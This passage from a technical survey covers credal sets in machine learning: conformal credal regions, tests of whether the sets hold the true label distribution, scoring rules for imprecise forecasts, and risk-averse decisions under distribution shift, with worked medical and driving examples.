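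Even a hundred annotators give only an estimate of the true distribution, and the guarantee applies to that estimate. Extending it to the true distribution requires a bound on the estimation error. If annotation noise changes the score by less than $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, one can extend the guarantee by calibrating at an error level of $(\alpha - \delta)/(1 - \delta)$ and adding $\epsilon$ to the threshold. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the adjusted level is 0.053. No general method is known for choosing $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

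The paper also reports experiments on artificial data, where the true distributions are known, that replaced each distribution with the frequencies in 1, 5, 10 or 100 sampled labels. With total variation distance, the credal sets still contained the true distribution often enough in almost every case, even with one label per input, but the threshold was larger when there were fewer labels. For example, if a model correctly predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, a single toss is always at distance 0.5 from the prediction. A credal set of that radius contains the true distribution but is useless, because it also includes practically every other possible bias.

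### Ambiguous labels

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, start from problems where experts disagree about the label, such as judging the risk of a skin condition. Their calibration data pair each input with a distribution obtained by combining expert opinions. They score a distribution $\lambda$ by how well it matches the network's class probabilities $p_k$, with higher scores for better matches:

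$$e(x, \lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(x).$$

(One minus this sum was among the five scores Javanmardi and colleagues tested.) The credal set contains every distribution whose score is at least a threshold, which is chosen so that about a share $\alpha$ of the calibration distributions score below it. The method then predicts the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least $1 - \delta$.

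For network 2's output and a threshold of 0.46, the condition is $0.5\lambda_A + 0.4\lambda_B + 0.1\lambda_C \geq 0.46$. The credal set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). "A or B" has a lower probability of 0.9 and A alone has 0.6, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the method predicts the set {A, B}. The network's own prediction has a score of 0.42, so it lies outside the credal set.

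The credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and the label set contains the correct label with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$. When $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, the second bound is 0.9025. As in the previous method, the guarantee assumes that the calibration distributions are accurate.

The experiments used artificial data, 1,947 dermatology cases with three levels of risk, and 3,000 CIFAR-10 images from three classes. Coverage of the distributions was close to $1 - \alpha$, and coverage of the labels exceeded the promised level. The label sets were usually smaller than those of an earlier method by Stutz and others, which includes a label if it ranks high enough under even one distribution in the credal set. The experiments do not show that using a credal set gives smaller label sets than ordinary conformal prediction, because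 Caprio and colleagues did not compare their sets with ordinary conformal sets adapted to ambiguous labels. They acknowledge that those sets are also generally smaller than the ones from the earlier method.

Caprio and colleagues also want to use the credal sets to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In two dermatology examples, the lowest entropy in the set was 0, and the highest was 1.091 bits in one and 0.991 bits in the other, so they concluded that all the uncertainty was epistemic. But with their scoring formula the lowest entropy is always 0, even for a case on which experts would never agree. The score is a weighted average of the $p_k$, so it is highest for the distribution that is certain of the network's top class, and that distribution belongs to every nonempty credal set.

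### From a credal set to a set of labels

The reverse problem is to choose labels when someone supplies a credal set. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, look for the smallest label set that contains the correct label with probability at least 0.9 under every distribution in the credal set. Their solution gives each class $k$ an inclusion probability $b_k$ and solves a linear program:

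$$\min_{b} \sum_k b_k \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_k b_k\, p_k \geq 0.9 \ \text{ for every corner } p \text{ of the credal set}.$$

For the hull of the three networks, the solution always includes A and B, and includes C two thirds of the time. Network 3 determines how often C is included, because it gives A and B a combined probability of only 0.70. Adaptive prediction sets, a popular precise method, would apply the same rule to the average prediction and include C 40% of the time. If network 3 were right, that set would contain the correct label with probability only 0.82. A practical drawback of the randomness is that two patients with identical scans could get different lists of diagnoses.

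Using the whole credal set also ensures that the expected number of labels never rises when better information shrinks the set, because shrinking it removes constraints from the linear program. In an example with two nested credal sets, replacing the larger set with the smaller one reduced the expected number of labels from 2.49 to 2.28. With adaptive prediction sets applied to the average prediction, the same change raised it from 2 to 2.23.

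The strength of the guarantee depends on what the user knows about the credal sets. If they always contain the true distribution, the label sets have conditional coverage of at least 0.9 for every input, which ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee. No real method produces such credal sets, so Javanmardi and colleagues could test this case only on artificial data.

If the credal sets contain the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, at least that share of inputs has conditional coverage of 0.9. To obtain such sets, they calibrated the total variation distance on first-order data, as described above. For CIFAR-10, with human annotations as the true distributions, the results were:

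| Share of credal sets containing the true distribution | Share of images with conditional coverage of at least 0.9 | Average coverage of the label | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 6.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

The label sets in the first row are very large because every image gets the same radius. When the network is certain about an image, a radius of 0.1 or less requires no second label, but a radius of 0.26 allows any of the other nine classes to have a probability of 0.26. The program then has to include each of those classes 62% of the time, which gives an average of 6.5 labels. A few badly predicted images in the calibration data can therefore enlarge the label sets for all the easy images.

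In the third case, nobody has verified the credal sets. The method then replaces 0.9 in the linear program with a stricter or looser requirement. It picks the loosest one for which about 90% of the calibration examples have conditional coverage of 0.9. Checking this requires the label distributions of those examples, although tens to a few hundred are often enough. If only single labels are available, the method can treat each as a distribution that is certain of that label, but the guarantee becomes approximate. Javanmardi and colleagues tested both versions on hulls of 12 neural networks. Each cell gives the share of inputs with conditional coverage of at least 0.9, followed by the average number of labels:

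| Dataset (number of classes) | No calibration | Single labels | Label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 52%, 1.09 | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI (3) | 61%, 2.00 | 90%, 2.35 | 91%, 2.40 |
| QualityMRI (2) | 33%, 1.36 | 77%, 1.81 | 94%, 1.93 |

Without calibration, the label sets missed the target for 39% to 67% of inputs, so an ensemble's credal set is a poor basis for a guarantee. Calibration with label distributions met the target on all three datasets, but on QualityMRI, a dataset on medical scan quality, it did so by including both classes in nearly every set. Calibration with single labels made no difference on CIFAR-10, presumably because the networks already predicted the recorded label often enough.

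The practical gain in this last case comes mainly from the label distributions. As the paper notes, the same calibration works for any method whose label sets grow with a single parameter, including one that starts from a precise prediction. The guarantee does not depend on the credal set, though a good one may give smaller label sets.

### An uncertainty score from all the p-values

Users of conformal prediction often measure uncertainty by the number of labels in the predicted set. This score is crude because it depends on a single error level and can take only a few values. At an error level of 0.1, for example, p-values of 1, 0.40 and 0.05 give two labels, and so do p-values of 1, 0.12 and 0.02, even though 0.12 is barely above the threshold.

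Chau and colleagues instead measure the size of the induced credal set, which depends on all the p-values. Maximum mean imprecision turns out to equal the second-largest p-value, so it is 0.40 for the first image and 0.12 for the second. If $\pi_1 \geq \pi_2 \geq \dots \geq \pi_K$ are the sorted p-values for $K$ classes and $\pi_{K+1} = 0$, the generalized Hartley measure is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} (\pi_j - \pi_{j+1}) \log_2 j.$$

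This gives 0.43 bits for the first image and 0.13 for the second. Each value is the average, over all error levels, of the logarithm of the number of labels in the conformal set. Computing it only requires sorting the p-values, instead of the usual sum over all sets of classes.

Conformal researchers used some of these scores before the credal interpretation was introduced, including the second-largest p-value, called unconfidence, and the sum of all p-values except the largest, called fuzziness. Chau and colleagues place both in a family that also contains the Hartley measure. Members of this family differ in how much weight they give to the less plausible labels. The credal set explains why these scores are reasonable, but it isn't needed to compute them.

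In their classification experiments, these scores often ranked inputs better than set size did for selective prediction and for detecting distribution shift. They beat scores computed directly from the classifier's probabilities only for some combinations of task and nonconformity score. The problem with consonance also affects them. The odd image with p-values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would have a maximum mean imprecision of only 0.02, so it would rank among the least uncertain.

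Chau and colleagues proved that scores of this kind can fail completely for regression. Suppose the nonconformity score is the size of the prediction error. For every input, the possible target values lie at every distance from the prediction, so all inputs have the same range of p-values. Dividing the error by an estimate of its usual size makes the predicted intervals wider for difficult inputs but leaves the range of p-values unchanged. The interval's width then carries information about difficulty that no measure of the induced credal set can recover.

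## Checking whether a credal set contains the true distribution

A credal set is valid for an input if it contains the true distribution of labels for that input. The conformal method of Javanmardi and colleagues guarantees validity with high probability over inputs when first-order data are available for calibration. Most credal sets have no such guarantee, so their validity needs to be checked.

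One label usually cannot show whether the credal set for an input contains the true distribution. Suppose the image in the running example turns out to be a B. Any distribution that gives B a positive probability could have produced that label, including many outside the credal set. The label would count against the set only if all its members gave B a probability close to zero. Several hundred independent labels for the same image would be enough for a direct check, but *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier et al., 2025) points out that datasets usually have only one label per input. Researchers therefore either use datasets with many labels per input or test a weaker property.

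### Coverage and tightness

With first-order data, a program can check whether each credal set contains the annotators' distribution. The share of inputs for which it does is the coverage, here of a distribution and not of a label. A model that always outputs the set of all distributions has a coverage of 1, so researchers also report how tight the sets are. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* defines efficiency as one minus the average width of the class intervals:

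$$E = 1 - \text{average over inputs of } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_k - l_k).$$

In the running example, the widths are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.20, so the efficiency is 0.76. Efficiencies are not comparable between problems with different numbers of classes. A model that assigns the interval [0, 1] to both A and B has an efficiency of 0 if these are the only classes, but 0.8 if there are eight others to which it assigns probability 0.

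Enlarging a set can only raise its coverage and lower its efficiency. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ChaosNLI, with networks trained on ordinary labels, changing decalibration's threshold $\alpha$ let a user choose almost any level of coverage or efficiency, but not both independently. On CIFAR-10, decalibration had a better trade-off between the two than the credal wrapper, but it was much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

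### Coverage in the probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues measured coverage on three image collections. MiceBone contains microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes, with about 15 annotations per image. QualityMRI has 310 magnetic resonance images in two classes. The third collection has 15,000 computer-generated circles and ellipses in six classes, some deliberately made to fall between two colours or shapes. For each method, they trained ten networks, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, and held out one fifth of each collection for testing. The last column gives the average total variation distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the annotators' distribution.

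| Collection | Method | Coverage, hull | Coverage, interval set | Average interval width | Error of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | Credal ensembling | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Credal wrapper | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | Relative likelihood | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| QualityMRI | Credal ensembling | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| | Credal wrapper | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
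| | Relative likelihood | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic | Credal ensembling | 23.0% | 30.5% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Credal wrapper | 21.3% | 29.6% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Relative likelihood | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Most of the sets are too small relative to the networks' errors. On MiceBone, the mean prediction was off by 0.22 or more, while the intervals were at most 0.16 wide on average. The networks' predictions were far closer to each other than to the annotators' labels. Replacing the hull with the larger interval set helped only a little.

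Credal ensembling and the wrapper use the same kind of ensemble, and the table gives scores for both shapes of set under each method. If credal ensembling dropped no networks here, as in the rest of the benchmark, the small differences between the two methods come only from separate training runs. On QualityMRI, which has about 60 test images, the gap between 23.3% and 26.7% is a difference of two images.

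The relative-likelihood method reached 83% coverage on QualityMRI, but its intervals spanned two thirds of the possible range. If the annotators' probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, intervals of that width placed without looking at the image would contain them 67% of the time. The ordinary ensembles did better relative to their width, with coverage of about 25% compared with 13% expected by chance. The relative-likelihood networks start out strongly biased towards different classes, and the roughly 220 training images may have been too few to remove that bias. On the synthetic images, with nearly 11,000 for training, the same method produced the narrowest intervals and the least accurate mean prediction. Its high coverage on QualityMRI is therefore no reason to expect wide intervals on other datasets.

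### Are annotators' votes the true distribution?

Hofman and colleagues call the distribution of votes a reasonable proxy for the true one, but it is noisy when there are few votes. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.5 and a model predicts the interval [0.43, 0.57], which contains it and is about as wide as the intervals on MiceBone. With 15 votes, the observed share lies in the interval only if seven or eight annotators choose the class. This happens 39% of the time, so the check would usually count a valid set as a failure. With the 51 or so labels per image in CIFAR-10H, the collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, the share would lie in the interval about 74% of the time.

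Unanimous votes cause a different problem. They put probability 1 on one class, which a network's softmax output can approach but never reach. The benchmark allows a tolerance of 0.005, so a set counts as covering a unanimous vote only if at least one of its networks gives that class a probability of about 0.995 or more. A set whose most confident network gives it 0.99 fails, although few users would care about the difference. Both effects lower the reported coverage, but they seem unlikely to explain figures as low as 3% when the mean predictions are also off by 0.22.

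Even unlimited votes measure only how people label an image, which may differ from the true distribution of the outcome. For example, people who know no Swahili might split evenly on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, although the answer is certain. Hofman and colleagues set this problem aside by treating annotation as part of the process that generates the data. This is reasonable when expert opinion largely defines the label, as with scan quality. It is harder to defend for a diagnosis that a later biopsy could confirm, because a credal set that contains the distribution of doctors' votes may still miss the probability of disease.

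### Testing for a calibrated member

A second approach needs only one label per input. A classifier $f$ is calibrated in distribution if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution $s$, each class occurs as often as predicted:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = s) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

A classifier that predicts the true distribution for every input is calibrated. So if every credal set contains the true distribution for its input, some choice of one member from each set gives a calibrated classifier. If no such choice does, at least one set does not contain the true distribution.

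*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier et al., 2022) introduced the first test of this kind. It looks for one set of weights, the same for all inputs, that makes the weighted average of an ensemble's predictions calibrated. The test can reject valid sets because the weights needed to match the true distribution may differ between inputs. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.8 for images from a new scanner and 0.3 for images from an old one. One network predicts 0.8 for the new scanner and 0.6 for the old one, and another predicts 0.5 and 0.3. The hull contains the true probability for both scanners, but matching it requires putting all the weight on the first network for the new scanner's images and all of it on the second for the old scanner's.

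Jürgens and colleagues let the weights depend on the input by training a further network to choose them. They train it with a proper scoring rule, a type of score for which reporting the true probabilities is best on average. The test then measures how far the weighted prediction is from being calibrated. Because few inputs receive the same prediction, it compares inputs whose predictions are similar. Even a calibrated prediction shows some error in a finite sample, so the test estimates how much error chance would produce by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the prediction itself. In their experiments, the new test controlled false alarms better than the old one and detected more of the real failures.

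Passing the test does not show that the credal sets contain the true distributions. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.9 for half the images and 0.1 for the other half, and the credal set is [0.45, 0.55] for every image. Predicting 0.5 every time is calibrated, because half the images are As, but no set contains the true probability. A weighting trained only to score well might predict 0.55 for the first half and 0.45 for the second, which is not calibrated, so the test could detect the failure. But if the weighting network could not distinguish the two halves, it would predict 0.5 for both and the sets would pass. Sets that contain every distribution also satisfy the test's hypothesis, so a pass is not very informative without a measure of the sets' size.

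Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but a failure rules out only the claim that the sets contain the true distribution for every input. Sets that contain it for 95% of inputs can still fail, even though they meet the weaker requirement of validity with high probability. The test also does not identify the inputs where the sets are wrong.

### Why scores do not reward honest intervals

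A natural response to poor coverage is to train networks directly to report honest sets. Rewarding honesty is easy when the report is a single distribution. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $r$ of heads and receives a loss of $(1-r)^2$ after heads and $r^2$ after tails. The forecaster's expected loss is lowest when $r$ equals their own probability of heads. A score is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's own probability gives a higher expected loss.

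Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper score exists for forecasts given as lower and upper probabilities. Their result assumes that the score is a single real number and changes continuously with the forecast.

Extending the squared loss above to intervals shows the difficulty. Suppose the report [0.3, 0.7] receives a loss of $L$ whichever side comes up. A report of exactly 0.5 receives a loss of 0.25 either way. If $L$ is above 0.25, an unsure forecaster gets a lower loss by claiming to know that the coin is fair. If $L$ is below 0.25, a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair gets a lower loss by pretending to be unsure. If $L$ is exactly 0.25, both reports receive the same loss, so neither forecaster has a reason to be honest.

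Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, slightly generalise the theorem and use it to argue that two views held by the philosopher James Joyce are inconsistent. The first is that degrees of belief are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, and the second is that degrees of belief should be represented by a set of probability functions.

The theorem means that minimising such a score over labels does not reliably produce honest credal sets in machine learning. Two of the single-network methods described earlier fit this pattern. The interval bounds of credal deep ensembles collapsed to single values when both halves of the loss covered all the images, and a perfectly trained random-set network would put no mass on larger sets.

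### Second-order predictions and evidential learning

The same problem affects networks that output a second-order distribution. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines losses that compare a predicted second-order distribution with an observed label. According to Javanmardi and colleagues, this paper and an earlier one by Bengs and colleagues prove that a learner cannot make unbiased predictions of epistemic uncertainty from such labels without strong prior assumptions about that uncertainty. If the target second-order distribution is already known, a learner can use a loss that favours it, but then it no longer needs to learn that distribution.

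An example with two mints shows why labels are not enough. The first mint makes only fair coins, while half of the second mint's coins have two heads and half have two tails. If we toss each coin once, the results are independent and equally likely to be heads or tails, whichever mint made the coins. Any loss computed from a prediction and one toss therefore has the same average for both mints, so the same prediction minimises it. This is also true when the prediction is a credal set, even though the right set would be the single point 0.5 for the first mint and the interval [0, 1] for the second. Tossing each coin twice would distinguish the mints, because the second mint's coins always give the same result both times.

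This argument assumes that the coins are unrelated. Methods that count similar training images, such as CreWare, avoid the problem by assuming that similar images have similar label distributions. The information then comes from that assumption and the counts, not from the loss.

Evidential networks output a Dirichlet distribution and often learn by minimising the average squared error over it. This average equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the Dirichlet, so adding evidence without changing the mean always lowers the loss. For a fair coin, the loss summed over both outcomes is 0.667 with no evidence, 0.524 with nine units of evidence for each side, and 0.5 in the limit of infinite evidence. These values are the same however many tosses the network was trained on.

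To stop the evidence from growing without limit, developers add a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards a flat one. The amount of evidence then depends on the penalty's weight, which Hofman and colleagues set to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The choice of $s$ in the imprecise Dirichlet model is different because real counts eventually outweigh the prior. Evidential networks may still rank some inputs usefully, but their evidence values are not counts of observations.

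### Announcing the decision rule first

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoid the impossibility result by dropping the assumption that the score is deterministic. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster which aggregation rule will turn a set of probabilities into a single one, such as averaging or taking the worst case. The forecaster can use the same rule to resolve their own indecision. Singh and colleagues show that a proper score with a randomly chosen aggregation rule can make it optimal for the forecaster to report the whole set truthfully.

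In a simple version for a coin, a random draw decides whether the squared loss applies to the lower or the upper end of the reported interval. A forecaster whose credal set is [0.3, 0.7] uses 0.3 as the probability of heads when the lower end counts and 0.7 when the upper end counts, so the best report is [0.3, 0.7]. Randomisation matters because a single rule reveals only part of the set. For instance, a rule that uses only the average can't distinguish [0.3, 0.7] from [0.4, 0.6].

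Honesty in this version depends on the forecaster judging each draw by that draw's rule. Reporting [0.3, 0.7] gives an average loss of 0.29 over the draw, whichever side of the coin comes up, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. A forecaster who cares only about the average loss would therefore still report 0.5. Ordinary training minimises this kind of average, so a network trained with this loss would move both ends of its interval to the observed frequency of heads. The scheme suits an expert who can adopt the decision-maker's rule, but this simple version does not provide a loss for learning credal sets from single labels.

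## Distribution shift and costly errors

A hospital that installs a new scanner will feed its classifier images unlike those in the training data, and some of the classifier's mistakes may be serious. Researchers claim that credal sets widen as inputs drift away from the training data, and that a system acting on these sets avoids severe losses. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a set can widen without changing any decision, and a system can avoid severe losses by being cautious on every input.

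### Several training distributions

Statistical learning theory normally assumes that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) instead start from several training sets, such as images from several hospitals, each with its own distribution. They use these to build a credal set of distributions over whole examples (an input with its label), not over the labels of one input. Assuming that this set contains the deployment distribution, they bound a model's expected loss. The classical bounds are special cases of theirs.

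Standard results are enough to derive a simple bound of this kind. Let $L_P(h)$ be the share of examples from distribution $P$ that model $h$ misclassifies. For a mixture of several distributions, this share is the same mixture of the separate error rates, so it never exceeds the largest of them. Suppose there are $N$ training sets of $n$ examples each and a finite collection $H$ of candidate models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ and every $Q$ in the hull of the training distributions satisfy

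$$L_Q(h) \leq \max_i \hat L_i(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N|H|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat L_i(h)$ is the observed error rate on training set $i$. With three hospitals, 2,000 images from each, 1,000 candidate models and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.052. A model with observed error rates of 4%, 6% and 9% therefore errs on at most 14.2% of images from any mixture of the three hospitals.

The bound does not cover a fourth hospital with a different scanner, because its data distribution is not a mixture of the first three. One of the constructions that Caprio and colleagues describe contaminates each training distribution, so that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples can come from any distribution. Credal sum-product networks do the same with their weights. The model might get all of the contaminated examples wrong, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound rises from 14.2% to 0.9 × 14.2% + 10%,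 or 22.8%. Data from the first three hospitals cannot show whether 0.1 is large enough.

The assumption can even fail for a distribution that was in the training data. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, the first training set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second of six 5s and two 6s. They set the lower probability of each number to its smallest nonzero frequency across the training sets, to avoid neglecting anything observed. This gives 4 a lower probability of 1/3, but the second training set has no 4s, so its frequencies lie outside the resulting credal set.

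A developer who trains for the worst case must also decide how much caution the eventual users will want. Suppose one model misclassifies 2%, 2% and 14% of images at the three hospitals and another misclassifies 8% at each. The first is better on average, but a clinic that might resemble the third hospital should prefer the second. In 2024, Singh and others proposed imprecise learning, a method that lets the user make this choice at deployment. Wang and colleagues, whose CreDRO trains each network for a different amount of shift, explain that imprecise learning handles all the possible amounts together by solving an optimisation problem with infinitely many objectives.

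### Learning while acting

Some systems keep learning after deployment, in environments that may react to them. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward. The simplest theory assumes that each action has a fixed reward distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead assigns each action $a$ an unknown credal set $K(a)$ of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from this set every round. In one example, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Two of the patient's symptoms follow known formulas with a few unknown parameters, while the third depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands.

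The agent's regret after $N$ rounds is the gap between the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the credal sets and the reward it actually gets against the worst adversary:

$$N \cdot \max_a \min_{p \in K(a)} E_p[r] \;-\; \min_{\text{adversary}} E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big].$$

Kosoy proved that, for credal sets defined by certain linear equations, an algorithm can keep the total regret over $N$ rounds roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The average regret per round then falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

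In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to tasks with several steps, such as driving a car among other drivers whose behaviour is only partly predictable. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their regret bound grows like $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its bound.

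The guarantee only requires the agent to compete with the best guaranteed reward, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges is easier than competing with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a detour always gives a reward of 14, while the credal set for a shortcut allows expected rewards between 5 and 20. The best guaranteed reward is 14, so an agent that always takes the detour has no regret, even if the shortcut would have given 20 every time. The agent has to do better only if one of its hypotheses is both more favourable and true.

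Low regret does not rule out accidents either. Kosoy's algorithm builds on the upper confidence bound method, which tries the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Such an agent has a reason to explore an unfamiliar shortcut, and a crash there counts only as lost reward. These bounds therefore support the claim that an agent can learn to act well under imprecise knowledge, but not that it will avoid disasters while learning.

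### Do the sets widen?

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tests the first claim most directly. It introduced CreWare, the method that builds a credal set by counting similar training images. In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood cell images, and tested on images corrupted in 11 ways at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew worse, accuracy fell sharply, but the average interval width barely rose for six earlier credal methods, while it rose substantially for CreWare. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption.

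Blur or noise can affect all the networks in an ensemble in the same way, whereas CreWare responds to how far an image is from the training data. The developers checked coverage only on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the experiment does not show that CreWare's intervals had the right width.

They also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, using the entropy difference as the score. The first three columns give AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last three for networks trained on BloodMNIST. Each ensemble method used ten networks.

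| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Places365 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST | BreastMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.920 | 0.773 | 0.440 | 0.025 |
| Credal ensembling, nothing dropped | 0.917 | 0.970 | 0.919 | 0.780 | 0.497 | 0.043 |
| CreDRO | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.761 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0.043 |
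| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.872 | 0.744 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.095 |

On CIFAR-10, CreWare beats the best earlier method by about 0.01 to 0.02. Its lead is similar when the score is the average interval width, so the result does not depend on using the entropy difference. On the medical images, most of the earlier methods fail badly. With the credal wrapper, a random breast scan, which the classifier was never trained to recognise, gets a higher uncertainty score than a random blood cell only 2.5% of the time. A user relying on these scores would therefore trust the classifier more on breast scans than on blood cells.

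The comparison includes only credal methods, so it cannot separate the benefit of the credal set from that of the features. The feature-density score described earlier, which uses no credal set, reached similar AUROCs against SVHN and Places365 in a different experiment. A simple distance to the training images might have done as well as CreWare here.

### Minimising the worst tail loss

A wider set protects nobody until a decision depends on it. The decision rule in the same paper combines a credal set with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst losses. At a level of $\tau = 0.1$, it is the average of the largest 10%. It can also be written as

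$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_v \Big\{ v + \frac{1}{\tau}\, E[\max(L - v, 0)] \Big\}.$$

The best $v$ is the threshold that separates the worst share $\tau$ of losses from the rest. For a fixed threshold, the system can handle each input separately by minimising the expected excess over $v$. With a cost $c(y, a)$ for taking action $a$ when the truth is $y$, the rule picks

$$\arg\min_a \; \max_{p \in K} \; \sum_y p(y)\, \max(c(y,a) - v,\, 0).$$

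This applies Gamma-maximin to the part of each cost above the threshold. The value of $v$ is chosen by trying a range of values on held-out data.

One of the paper's tests is a simulated hospital triage problem, and its costs also suit the running example. Suppose classes A, B and C are healthy, flu and sepsis, and the threshold is 6.

| Action | Healthy | Flu | Sepsis | Expected cost, average prediction | Largest expected excess over 6 |
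|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 4.56 | 4.2 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 | 5.80 | 2.4 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.77 | 1.4 |

An ordinary ensemble that minimises expected cost would send the patient home. The tail-loss rule selects intensive care with either the hull or the interval credal set. The 4.2 for sending the patient home is the excess of 14 for sepsis multiplied by the upper probability of sepsis, 0.30.

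Here the threshold alone would be enough, because intensive care also has the lowest expected excess under the average prediction. The credal set makes a difference when a lack of data leads the model to assign sepsis a probability of zero. Sending the patient home would then appear to have no risk of a loss above 6.

To produce this problem, the simulation left septic patients in one unusual subgroup nearly absent from the training data, with about six examples instead of the 120 expected from their natural frequency. CreWare with the tail-loss rule had a CVaR of 6.7, compared with 10.2 for a network that minimised expected cost, but its mean cost was higher, at 1.97 compared with 1.63. Applying the same rule to the network's probabilities or to the credal wrapper's sets also lowered the tail cost, but at about three times the mean cost, because nearly everyone went to intensive care.

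With 30 examples from the subgroup, CreWare no longer had an advantage over the credal wrapper. Its tail cost was 6.49, compared with 6.36 for the wrapper, while the ordinary network improved to 7.4. The simulation also suits CreWare particularly well, because it places the unusual patients far from everyone else in a space where distance is meaningful.

### Tail losses on tissue images

The paper's main test of the full method used PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes, again with five levels of corruption. It compared CreWare with the credal wrapper under the same decision rule and with two networks trained directly to minimise tail loss. CreWare's CVaR was equal to or lower than theirs at every severity and for every $\tau$ tested. Its mean loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

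These losses measure the quality of the predicted probabilities, not the harm done by decisions. The loss used was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so it has no upper limit. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, while one that always gives each of the nine classes 1/9 always has a loss of about 2.2. Spreading probability across the classes therefore reduces the tail loss even if the prediction contains no information about the image. In the paper's tests, enlarging the credal sets until they contained every distribution produced uniform predictions, which had a good CVaR but a poor mean loss. Under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, CreWare's advantage grew less with corruption than it did under the log loss.

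Minimising tail loss also distorts the predicted probabilities, which could mislead a doctor who took them at face value. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2 and the loss threshold is 0.5, the best prediction is (0.61, 0.39). A probability of 0.61 already brings the loss for the more likely class down to the threshold, and reducing it further has no benefit.

### A car and a dangerous shortcut

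The driving task is a small grid in which a car must reach a goal. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it crash. Its expected reward is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always yields a reward of 14. The agent plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but only $k$ of each hazard cell, with $k$ between 1 and 50.

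The developers compared three agents. The first maximises expected reward using the observed crash frequencies, and it usually takes the shortcut. The second uses the same frequencies but minimises the CVaR at $\tau = 0.1$. It takes the detour once the data contain enough crashes, but if they contain none, it estimates the crash risk as zero and drives into the hazard.

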